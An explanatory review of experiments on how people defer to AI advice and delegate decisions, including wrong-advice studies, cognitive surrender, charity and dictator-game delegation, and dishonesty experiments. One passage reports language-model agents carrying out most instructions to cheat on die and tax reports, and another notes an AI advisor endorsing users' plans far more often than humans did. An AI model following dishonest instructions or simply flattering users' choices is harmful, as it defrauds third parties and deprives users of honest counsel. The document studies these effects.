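How much people defer also depends on who they are. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises eight experiments by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, in which lay people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. In one experiment, 70 experts relied on the algorithm less than 301 lay people did, and heavily discounted any advice. Most of the experiments below recruited members of the public online, who may follow an AI more readily than an experienced loan officer would.

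### Why researchers give wrong advice

When an AI gives good advice and the user gets the right answer, she may have checked the advice, reached the same answer alone, or copied it without reading. Researchers can help separate these possibilities by making the AI give wrong advice. Someone who knows the answer and relies on the AI sensibly should reject the advice, while someone who always follows the AI will get the answer wrong. If researchers randomly decide who gets the AI, they can also calculate how much harm the wrong advice does. For example, if people solve 46 percent of puzzles alone and 32 percent with wrong advice, the advice prevented a right answer on at least 14 of every 100 puzzles.

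The drawback is that participants don't know the researchers chose or altered the AI to be unreliable, and they bring expectations from AI systems that are usually right. The experiments therefore show how people respond to a wrong answer when they have had little chance to learn that the AI is unreliable, but not how often people make mistakes with a real system.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

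In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether having an AI answer available makes people less willing to admit ignorance. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and the language model they used got nearly all of them wrong.

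In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people who could consult the AI declined 6 percent. The live AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. This time, people without AI declined 44 percent of the questions, and people with it declined 3 percent.

The other three experiments added money. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The third of the five included confidence ratings, which may have encouraged guessing, so the fourth dropped them and reminded participants of the payments before every question. Its results were as follows, with the wrong answers calculated by subtraction:

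| Condition | Right | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI, no payments | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, payments | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, payments | 16% | 8% | 76% |

When no money was at stake, access to the AI added 47 wrong answers per 100 questions. About 30 of them replaced an "I don't know", and about 17 replaced a right answer. The lost right answers are stronger evidence of deference, because participants who would otherwise have said "I don't know" had no right answer to give up and no money to lose by copying the AI.

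Payments made people consult the AI less (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3), decline more often and answer more accurately, but did not undo the AI's effect. Under the payment rule, the average participant would have lost about 3 cents without the AI and 36 cents with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payments on declining, but they did not find this in any of the three experiments.

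Confidence may explain why the payments had so little effect. In the experiment that measured it, confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake. With money at stake, the averages were 38 and 74. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile if the answer is more than 50 percent likely to be right, so people who were 74 percent sure had no reason to decline, even though only 17 percent of their answers were right. The researchers suggest that a fluent AI answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. The ratings are at least as consistent with people keeping the same threshold and the AI's answer raising their confidence above it.

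In the last experiment, participants saw the AI's answer without asking for it, much like a recommendation at the top of a loan file. They declined to answer only 1 percent of the questions when no money was at stake, and 7 percent of their answers were right, compared with 27 percent without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues contrast these results with older research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards someone else's advice. The comparison is loose, because people in the older studies had their own estimates and many film viewers had none. The researchers also argue that sensible delegation can't explain the results, since the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. When the researchers tried some of the best language models on the same questions, all of the models failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone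 used to those models could therefore reasonably have expected a good answer.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used an AI that was right about half the time, so they could measure both the benefits and the harms of deferring to it. They distinguish cognitive offloading, where a person gives a tool one part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning, from "cognitive surrender", where the person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. For example, a loan officer is offloading when she has software add up the accounts, but surrendering when she clicks "decline" because the software recommends it.

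The three experiments had 1,372 participants and used seven puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI access could ask a chatbot. It randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

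In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot, which they consulted on a little over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. Accuracy across all puzzles, whether or not people consulted the chatbot, was:

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available, giving the right answer | 71.0% |
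| AI available, giving the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People with the chatbot were also more confident (77 out of 100, compared with 65), and their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers.

The 80 percent figure probably overstates deference. It covers only puzzles on which people chose to ask the chatbot, and they may have asked because they were stuck. The wrong advice was also the answer that many people give without any help. A participant who thought of "10 cents", asked the chatbot and read "10 cents" counts as having followed it. Participants didn't give an answer before seeing the advice, so there is no way to tell how many changed their minds and how many already agreed. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is better evidence, because it is a difference between randomly assigned groups.

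In the same figures, people with access to this unreliable chatbot still solved about 51 percent of the puzzles on average, slightly more than people without it. If users' responses to right advice and to wrong advice did not change with the AI's reliability, access would improve accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 36 percent of the time.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit per puzzle lowered accuracy without AI from 47 to 33 percent but did not significantly change how well people distinguished right advice from wrong. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They overrode wrong advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the control group, and also followed right advice slightly more often. Because Shaw and Nave introduced the payments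 and the feedback together, either could have caused the improvement. Feedback probably mattered, since it showed participants that the chatbot made mistakes. In the film experiments, payments without feedback improved accuracy only slightly.

Across the three experiments, Shaw and Nave classify people's responses to wrong advice as surrender in 73 percent of cases, offloading in 20 percent, and failed attempts to override it in 7 percent. These categories depend only on the final answer, so someone who read the chatbot's explanation closely, tested it and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, as does someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation. People who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed it less often. Both findings could reflect careless copying or a failure to spot the mistake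 despite checking.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the research as evidence of a third mode of thinking, alongside intuition and deliberation and as influential as either. The experiments show that an AI's answer can strongly affect a person's answer, but not that a third mode of thinking is needed to explain this. No group received advice from a person, and a confident friend who gave the same wrong answers might have had a similar effect.

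### When advice is persuasive but changes little

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with a human advisor on a decision that has no right answer. The experiment had 572 participants, some of whom served as the human advisors. Before a lottery draw for a real £97 prize, each decision-maker chose how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity, either after a live chat with an AI or another participant, or without any chat.

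People found the AI much more trustworthy than the human adviser (d = 0.92) and its advice much more convincing (d = 0.91). Yet average donations did not differ significantly: £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. In the two advice groups, the amount people had in mind before the chat accounted for about two thirds of the variation in what they gave.

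The title's claim that neither kind of advice changes behaviour is too strong. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between AI advice and no advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more, so the AI may have made people noticeably less generous. The AI's advice was also unlikely to change anyone's decision much, because it endorsed the person's plan in 87 percent of the conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisors. When the researchers put the decision to the same AI without a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged about £37. An advisor that adapts to its user in this way is less likely to take over the decision, but also less likely to give the user a reason to reconsider it.

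### How the AI gives its advice

Designers can try to keep people thinking by changing when the AI responds and what it offers. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, compared two assistants for choosing investment funds. RecommendAI listed funds to buy or sell when users pressed a button. ExtendAI first required users to write down their plan and reasons, then added comments to their text, such as a warning that two funds overlapped. ExtendAI was meant to avoid recommending particular funds.

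Only 21 people took part in the study, each using both assistants, and the researchers ran no significance tests. With ExtendAI, 23 percent of trades were not in the user's original plan, while 45 percent of trades with RecommendAI came from the AI's suggestions. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that RecommendAI had twice the influence. Some people may have intended to make the suggested trades anyway, and RecommendAI users had written no plan to compare them with.

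In interviews, one participant said he had followed RecommendAI "without thinking too much about it", and another felt that ExtendAI gave her "a bit more control and agency". But a third said he had probably reflected more with RecommendAI, and a fourth found RecommendAI more work because it gave a lot of information and he wanted to check every point. Eleven participants preferred RecommendAI and ten preferred ExtendAI. People who had worked out a detailed plan for ExtendAI sometimes dismissed its comments, and one admitted that he just wanted to believe in his own idea, so sticking to a plan does not always show good independent judgement. Participants also moved a slider to show whether they or the AI had made the decision. Reicherts and colleagues report only the questionnaire items on which the assistants differed meaningfully, and they do not report the slider result, so the two assistants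 probably scored about the same on it.

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, compared designs on a much larger scale in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). It analysed the answers of 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States to short scenarios, each built around a known decision-making bias. One group had no AI. Another could choose to consult a chatbot, a third had to send it at least one message before answering, and a fourth had to consult a version that asked reflective questions instead of giving answers.

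Compulsory advice from the ordinary chatbot had the largest effects. In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned of a better room that was free. A large non-refundable payment, compared with a small one, increased the share who stuck with the hotel by 29 percentage points without AI and by 16 points with compulsory advice. In another scenario, a taxi driver had chosen the more reliable route. Learning that the passenger had missed a flight made people 32 points more likely to abandon that route next time without AI, and 10 points more likely with the advice. The advice also made people's estimates of daily births in the United States depend much less on a random number they had just seen.

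In a fourth scenario, the AI made the bias worse. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included the printed magazine. Some also saw a decoy, which offered only the printed magazine at the same price as the expensive subscription. Adding the decoy reduced the share who chose the cheap subscription by about 10 percentage points without AI and about 30 with compulsory advice. In BIT's own trials, the chatbot sometimes identified the decoy as a trick but still recommended the expensive subscription.

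If a person would decide on reflection that money already spent is not a good reason for a choice, advice that helps her ignore it brings her choice closer to her own reasons. In the magazine scenario, however, the same chatbot moved people further from their reasons. The reflective version made a clear difference only in a moral dilemma, where people's answers to two similar cases became more consistent, although one might expect this version to protect autonomy best.

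These comparisons are less reliable than one would expect from the sample size, because many people quit when they had to talk to the AI. The share who finished was 94 percent without AI, 83 percent with optional advice, 70 percent with compulsory advice and 65 percent with the reflective version. Those who stayed may have been more patient or fonder of chatbots. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, the dropout could shrink or reverse some of the results.

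### What happens when the AI is taken away

An officer can reject a bad recommendation only if she can still judge a file herself. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether brief AI help weakens this ability. In three experiments with 1,222 people, one group worked on problems with an AI that supplied right answers on request, and the other worked without it. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. People could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers used skipping to measure giving up.

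| Experiment | Solved after AI help | Solved without earlier AI help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. The rule removed 26 percent of the group without AI and only 3 percent of the group with it, which left a stronger comparison group. For the second experiment, the researchers instead based exclusions on a test taken before the AI appeared. The effect on problems solved fell from d = 0.45 to d = 0.20 (p = .019), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant (p = .239). The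 loss of unaided performance appeared in all three experiments, so it is better supported than the loss of persistence, which was significant in two.

In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. Those who asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, compared with 76 percent for those who asked for hints. People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may already have been less interested in fractions, although the groups had scored about the same beforehand.

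Some of the difference may come from missed practice rather than harm caused by using the AI. People in the comparison group had just worked through eleven or twelve problems and seen the right answer after each mistake, while many in the AI group had practised very little. A third group that spent the ten minutes on something unrelated would help separate these explanations. If it did as badly as the AI group, the AI would have prevented an improvement without making anyone worse. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a related pattern among students learning mathematics, where using generative AI was associated with less lasting knowledge. It contrasts this with calculators, which save effort but leave the reasoning to the student.

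Nobody tested participants an hour or a day later, so the effect may be brief. BIT also removed its chatbot and gave people two new scenarios, about sunk costs and decoys. Those who had used the AI did not perform significantly better or worse than the others. The tasks differ, though, since avoiding a sunk-cost mistake takes less practice and effort than solving fractions.

Liu and colleagues measured people's ability to act alone, which is different from autonomy. Someone who doesn't care about fractions may have her own good reasons to let a machine do them, even if she gets worse at them. Losing a skill threatens a person's autonomy when it removes an option she wants to keep. An officer who can no longer read accounts may be free to override the AI but have no grounds for doing so. She can accept that loss autonomously only if she knows about it. Participants in these experiments couldn't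 weigh the loss because they didn't know that the AI would be taken away.

### When following is one's own choice

People can follow AI advice without losing their autonomy, just as they follow doctors, maps and accountants. If the officer wants to avoid loans that customers can't repay, and has good evidence that the AI predicts repayment better than she does, following it serves her goal better than overriding it to feel independent. In Douer and Meyer's quality-control experiments, the weaker participants overrode the system and would have scored higher by copying it. Shaw and Nave agree that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best choice when the system is statistically better.

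The argument justifies deference only if the officer's evidence concerns files like the one in front of her and she is ready to stop following the AI if its record gets worse. Research reviewed in *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on algorithms in college advising, suggests that people partly meet this standard. In one study, people relied on algorithms when the algorithms performed better than humans and when time was short. In another, people relied on algorithms too much when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable.

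This reply applies to much of the evidence from wrong advice. A film viewer who had no idea what colour the turtle was, and whose experience of chatbots was mostly good, acted reasonably in accepting an answer. Puzzle-solvers who asked because they were stuck also acted reasonably, and their chatbot, though unreliable, raised their average score. The reply also applies to people who corrected a sunk-cost mistake after reading a sound argument against it.

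This reply works less well for film viewers who would have been right alone but gave a wrong answer with the AI. Trusting AI can be a sensible general policy even if it sometimes leads to such errors, but a person who remembers the film has better evidence about the turtle than the AI's record provides. The reply is even weaker for participants who received feedback after each puzzle. They could see that the chatbot was often wrong, and it did not help them overall: they solved 63 percent of the puzzles with it and 64 percent without it. Yet when they consulted it and it was wrong, they still followed it 58 percent of the time. The reply also does not help the investor who said that he had followed RecommendAI without much thought, unless he had earlier decided, for his own reasons, that it deserved this trust.

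For the charity donations, it is unclear what would make one advisor better than another. An AI may know more about malaria, but a record of accurate predictions cannot settle how much of her own money a person should give away, because that depends on what she values.

To test the reply directly, researchers could tell participants how often an AI is right, vary that figure between groups, and record each participant's first answer before showing the advice. Participants' deference would be based on their reasons if they switched answers far more often for an AI that was right 90 percent of the time than for one that was right half the time, but not if they switched equally often for both.

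Even reasonable deference can defeat the purpose of having a person in the process. In the earlier example, an officer and an AI each judge 90 percent of files correctly and make unrelated mistakes. If she judges independently, they will disagree on 18 percent of the files, which the bank can then examine more closely, and both will be wrong on only 1 percent. If she sensibly concludes that the AI is as good as she is and copies it to save time, her decisions will be as accurate as before. But they will never disagree, so no disagreement will flag the 10 percent of files that the AI gets wrong.

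## Handing decisions to AI when money is at stake

A loan officer may copy an AI's recommendation because she thinks it is more accurate than she is, because the file bores her, or because she doesn't want to be the one who turned the applicant down. If her manager asked, she would probably say that the AI is accurate, whatever her real reason. Economists therefore prefer to observe choices in which people stand to lose something. A person's claim that she values deciding for herself is more believable if she turns down a £50 bonus for letting the system decide than if she only makes the claim on a questionnaire. Similarly, if people delegate unpleasant decisions more often when others can punish them, they are probably trying to avoid punishment, even if they deny it.

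Even when a choice costs someone money, it doesn't show why they made it. The officer who turns down the bonus may value making the decision herself, or she may expect the system to make mistakes that she will have to clear up. To distinguish between such motives, experimenters change one feature of the situation at a time and check whether people choose differently.

### Delegating to avoid punishment

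Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested the suspicion that leaders delegate unpopular decisions so that someone else takes the blame. Their experiment didn't involve AI, but many that do are modeled on it. Four players shared 20 points, each worth about $2.40. Player A could choose a fair split, with 5 points for everyone, or an unfair one, with 9 points each for A and B and 1 point each for two receivers. A could also leave the choice to B, whose payoffs were the same as A's. One of the receivers could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the others. Bartling and Fischbacher used these deductions to measure how responsible the receivers held each player.

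| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| A delegated to B, who chose it | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| A delegated to a die, which produced it | 3.0 | 0.7 |

When receivers could punish, 56 percent of the 36 A players delegated, compared with 17 percent of 35 when receivers couldn't. With punishment possible, A players who delegated earned an average of 5.9 points, while those who decided themselves averaged 4.7 or 4.8, depending on their choice.

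Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a formula that assigns responsibility by how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair split. In their main experiment, that probability was about 39 percent before anyone moved. It rose to 40 percent when A delegated, because 40 percent of the B players chose unfairly, and to 100 percent when B did so. A's move therefore accounts for 1 of the 61 points of increase, or about 2 percent of the responsibility, yet A received a quarter of the two players' combined punishment. Strictly, the formula should use the receivers' own expectations of how people would behave, and these may have differed from the observed rates. The receivers may also have blamed A for passing up the chance to guarantee a fair result.

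Delegating to the die protected A, but much less than delegating to B did. In the die version of the game, A players who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.6 points. Delegating to an AI should offer limited protection if people think of it as something like a die, and more if they think of it as something like a person.

Delegating a decision can also reduce the credit people receive for it. *Receiving credit* (Argenton, Potters and Yang, 2022) reports that participants rewarded someone more for making a fair decision herself than for leaving it to a delegate who made the same one. Someone who expects the outcome to look good therefore has a reason not to delegate.

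### A choice between two charities

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave 5,639 participants across two experiments a real moral decision and the option to delegate it. The choice was between a 5-dollar donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and a 7-dollar donation that would buy vitamin A supplements for seven children. The net was the default. The researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten.

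Before choosing, some participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and others could delegate it to another participant, whose own choice the researchers would then copy. People who delegated never had to face the choice or learned which charity received the money. They knew nothing about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated the same kind of people who served as human delegates.

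In the first experiment, with 800 people who were mostly students, 17 percent delegated to the AI and 7 percent to another person. In the second, with representative samples from Germany and the United States, 28 percent delegated to the AI and 18 percent to another person. When the decision was theirs to make, participants were more willing to delegate it to a machine than to a stranger, although most decided for themselves. Earlier research had found that people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions.

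To test whether people were shifting responsibility, Hüholt and Szech made the decision hypothetical for half of the second sample. If delegation relieves people of a burden, they should delegate more often when a child's health really depends on the answer.

| Decision | Delegated to AI | Delegated to a person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 30% | 16% | 14 points |
| Hypothetical | 26% | 21% | 5 points |

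People delegated to the AI more often when the decisions were real, as predicted, but the evidence is marginal (p = .036). They delegated to a person less often when the decisions were real (p = .003), which was not predicted. The paper describes delegation to AI as 40 percent less likely in the hypothetical version, but that figure comes from comparing the change for the AI with the change for the human delegate. Delegation to the AI itself was about 13 percent less likely. More than half of the increase in the gap between AI and human delegates came from people's reluctance to let a stranger make a real decision.

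A desire to shift responsibility doesn't explain this pattern on its own, since it should have made human delegates more attractive too. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people feel a duty to decide if the alternative is another person, whereas an AI offers an excuse because nobody knows how good it is at moral decisions. But the pattern could also arise if people think an AI decides better than a stranger, since they would then use the AI more and the stranger less when the result matters.

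The reasons participants gave in the first experiment fit this simpler account. About 400 people could delegate to each option, and 68 chose the AI while 27 chose the person. Thirteen of those who chose the AI (19 percent) and 12 of those who chose the person (44 percent) said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Thirty people who chose the AI said they expected a better decision, compared with only one who chose the person. By their own account, about as many people in each group wanted to escape responsibility, and the AI attracted more delegators because they thought it would choose well.

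Hüholt and Szech question these answers. After the decision, all participants in their second experiment rated the AI's ability to make such choices from 1 to 5. Among people who could delegate to the AI, the average was 2.81 when the decision was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical (d = 0.17). Among people who could delegate only to another person, it was 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned participants to these conditions at random, so the conditions must have influenced the ratings. They infer that people persuade themselves of the AI's ability because they want to use it.

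The inference is plausible, but the effect is small, and even the highest average was below the middle of the scale. Participants rated the AI after deciding, so they may have raised their opinion of it to justify having used it, rather than to give themselves permission to use it. Researchers could test this by asking participants about the AI's ability before telling them they may delegate. If those earlier opinions predicted delegation just as well, self-deception would not be needed to explain the result.

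People who delegated also reported less responsibility, by about 0.8 points on the five-point scale if they delegated to a person and 1.0 if they delegated to the AI. But the scale partly measured how much responsibility people wanted, and those who wanted little may have delegated for that reason. The first experiment also gave mild evidence against the idea that people delegate to escape guilt. Half of the participants had to decide which of two donation vouchers to destroy. The researchers expected this to make the AI more attractive, but 16 percent delegated to it, compared with 18 percent in the version about giving.

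### Involving ChatGPT in a selfish choice

In the charity experiments, delegating saved people the trouble of choosing, but in Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), it made the experiment take much longer. Participants played a dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has to accept the result. The person dividing the money had 10 dollars and could involve ChatGPT, which would carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35 percent of participants involved ChatGPT despite the delay.

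Participants who involved ChatGPT gave the recipient significantly less. In a control condition, a simple computer program followed the same procedure in ChatGPT's place, so the researchers could separate the effect of seeing the AI as an agent from the effect of having any intermediary. They conclude that many people treat the AI as able to share responsibility, which makes being selfish feel easier.

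Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so the lower transfers could reflect who chose it rather than how it affected them. People who already planned to keep most of the money may have involved it more often. This explanation is less likely because generous people, who normally give more, were more likely to involve ChatGPT than selfish people were. If that were the only difference between the groups, those who involved ChatGPT should have given more. Researchers could settle the question by assigning ChatGPT to some participants at random.

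Participants who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it. However, people may assign responsibility to fit what they have already done, which is also a weakness of the responsibility ratings in the charity experiments. Participants may also have involved the AI out of curiosity, since a conversation with ChatGPT may be more worth waiting for than a plain program.

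An AI partner seems to make less difference when people don't choose their partner. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) studied a dictator game in which either two humans or a human and a machine jointly made the dictator's decision. The type of partner had no significant effect on how responsible or guilty people felt, and only a small, insignificant effect on what they chose. Being able to choose an AI may matter more than having one, because people who want an excuse can then choose it.

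It is less clear whether the excuse convinces other people. According to Hüholt and Szech's summary, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) found that people punished decision-makers less for a bad outcome if the decision-makers had delegated the task to a machine. An earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl found that observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a person. Both results could be true, since an observer may disapprove of the delegation and still think the machine deserves part of the blame for a failure.

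### Precise instructions and vague goals

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) examined what people ask a machine to do. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reporting earned 35 cents, and reporting a six every time earned 60.

In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a program to report for them in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 5". Others picked one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from, which were honest, partly dishonest or entirely sixes. The rest set a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second experiment, with 801 people, gave participants in the three machine groups the choice between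 delegating and reporting themselves. The share who were honest was about the same in both:

| Who reported, and how people gave instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program following exact rules | 75% |
| A program learning from chosen examples | 50% |
| A program with a goal set on a dial | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the decline by the moral discomfort of spelling out a lie. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 5" knows exactly what she is doing, while someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the details to the machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview with two of the researchers, compares this to asking someone to minimise your tax burden and ignoring how they do it, instead of telling them which lie to put on the form.

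The percentages are not fully comparable across methods. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have been counted as honest 14 percent of the time, almost exactly the observed figure. With the examples, a random choice would have counted as honest 33 percent of the time. Some people may also have chosen a middle position because it looked reasonable. But when Köbis and colleagues repeated the analysis using the numbers reported instead of these categories, their main findings held. The evidence therefore supports the order of the methods better than the size of the drop from 95 to 15 percent.

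Exact rules lowered honesty from 95 to 75 percent, which the researchers hadn't expected. Vagueness also can't explain this drop, because these participants had to specify every false number. Having a machine submit the report, or deciding on all the reports in advance, may have been enough to make some of them more willing to cheat.

In the second experiment, about half of the participants delegated, regardless of which method was available. The researchers had predicted that more people would delegate if they could use examples or a dial, since these made cheating easier to deny. Vague instructions seem to have made people more dishonest once they delegated, but no more likely to delegate.

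Later experiments compared machines with human agents. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no significant difference between instructions for a person and for a machine (p = .12). In a similar experiment on declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, people asked machines to declare 83 percent of their income and humans to declare 85 percent, a small but statistically significant difference. Human agents carried out only 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The machine agents, four language models that newer ones have since replaced, carried out about 95 percent of these instructions in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task. Delegating to a machine can therefore increase cheating even if people don't ask for more, because it removes a person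 who might have refused.

### Dishonest advice

An AI can encourage dishonesty through advice alone. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, using a similar task in which the person still made the report. They paid 367 people to write advice that encouraged either honesty or lying, then trained GPT-J, an early language model, on these texts to produce its own advice. Another 1,817 people read one piece of advice, or none, then rolled a die in private and reported the result. One participant in ten received real payment, at 50 pence per point.

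Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports would average 3.5. People without advice reported 4.0 on average, so some of them lied. Among people who didn't know who had written their advice, the averages were:

| Advice | Written by AI | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging honesty | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| Encouraging lying | 4.59 | 4.58 |

Advice to lie made people lie more, but advice to be honest had no detectable effect. Telling people that the advice came from an AI didn't weaken its effect, and their average report was 4.61. This is a problem for rules that rely on labelling AI-generated text to protect people from bad advice.

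Participants also divided responsibility for their report on a scale from 0 (fully their own) to 100 (fully the advisor's). Among those who knew the source of the advice, the average was 28 with an AI advisor and 27 with a human one, so people kept most of the responsibility in both cases. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 6 points, so a large difference is unlikely. Like the slider in the bank studies, this scale has a fixed total, so it can't show whether people felt less responsible than they would have without advice.

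The advice may have made lying feel less wrong by leading people to think that others would lie in their place, rather than by letting them share responsibility with the advisor. People who had read advice to lie thought lying was more common (76 out of 100, compared with 67 after advice to be honest) and more justifiable (41 compared with 28).

### Telling the motives apart

People might delegate to shift responsibility, to save effort, or because they expect a better decision. Each explanation predicts a different response to certain changes in an experiment:

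| Change | If people shift responsibility | If people save effort | If people expect a better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others can punish whoever decides | More delegation | No change | No change |
| Delegating takes longer than deciding | No change | Less delegation | No change |
| People learn that the AI decides no better than they do | Less delegation, if they need its ability as an excuse | No change | Less delegation |
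| The decision becomes real instead of hypothetical | More delegation | More delegation, if keeping the decision means more work | More delegation to a capable AI |

The last of these changes, which Hüholt and Szech used, is the least informative because all three motives can produce the same result. In their hypothetical version, people who kept the decision never had to choose a charity, whereas in the real version they had to choose one within 20 seconds. Making the decision real therefore added both responsibility and work. Participants who found the choice very difficult delegated more than twice as often as those who found it very easy, which fits any of the three motives.

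The ChatGPT game comes closer to isolating responsibility as a motive. The delay makes saving time an unlikely motive, and an AI that only carries out a transfer can do little to improve the decision. But the result applies to selfish choices, which people can feel guilty about. In the charity experiments, both options helped children and neither affected the participant's own payment, so there was less guilt to avoid and more reason to want good judgement.

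Adding an AI to Bartling and Fischbacher's game would provide a more direct test. Player A could delegate to a person, to an AI or to a die, and receivers could punish A in some groups but not in others. If the possibility of punishment made people delegate to the AI much more often, they would be using it to avoid blame. The receivers' deductions would also show whether delegating to the AI reduced A's punishment, and whether it did so as much as delegating to a person or only as much as delegating to a die.

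Researchers can also measure in money how much relief delegation provides. In a registered plan called *Estimating peoples’ dilution of responsibility through delegation*, participants can split 6 pounds equally or pay for the right to keep 5 and leave 1 for someone else. Researchers would compare how much participants pay with and without delegation. If a person would pay at most 80 pence to be selfish directly but 1.30 pounds to be selfish through a delegate, the relief is worth 50 pence to her.

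### What people give up to decide for themselves

If people value deciding for its own sake, they also lose something by delegating. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) developed a way to measure this value by looking for the point at which a person is indifferent between keeping a decision and giving it up. Just offering people the chance to delegate wouldn't work, because someone who refuses may distrust the delegate or dislike risk.

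In their game, a principal and an agent (both human) could earn money from a project. Whoever held the decision right picked one of two versions of the project and an effort level, which was costly and set the probability of success. The principal stated the minimum effort the agent would have to make for her to hand over the decision. At exactly that level, keeping and delegating should be equally attractive to her. Each option amounts to a lottery, with known chances of known payments. Later, the researchers showed her the same two lotteries without mentioning the game and found the sure amount that she considered as good as each one. They then calculated:

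value of the decision right = sure amount for the delegation lottery − sure amount for the control lottery

Suppose a participant was indifferent between delegating and keeping control in the game, but values the lottery from delegating at 117 points and the lottery from keeping control at 100. Having the decision must then have been worth 17 points to her. On average, participants valued the delegation lotteries 16.7 percent more than the control lotteries, so they had given up a noticeable sum to keep control. The value of control rose with the amount of money at stake, which suggests that it isn't just a fixed preference for pressing the button oneself.

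This premium might differ for delegating to an algorithm, depending on why people want control. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, tested three motives in France and Japan: independence from other people, power, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance was significant in either country. People who mainly want to rely on themselves should be about as reluctant to give a decision to an AI as to a person, whereas an AI would bother them less if they mainly disliked being subject to another person's will.

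*Choose Your Agent* (2026) addresses the same question in a negotiation experiment, but doesn't measure a price in this way. Participants could use an AI as an advisor, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. Those who preferred the advisor mostly said they wanted to keep full control, although using the advisor took more mental effort than using the delegate. The paper calls this a "control premium", but the evidence is people's stated reasons, and some participants may have kept control because they expected to negotiate better.

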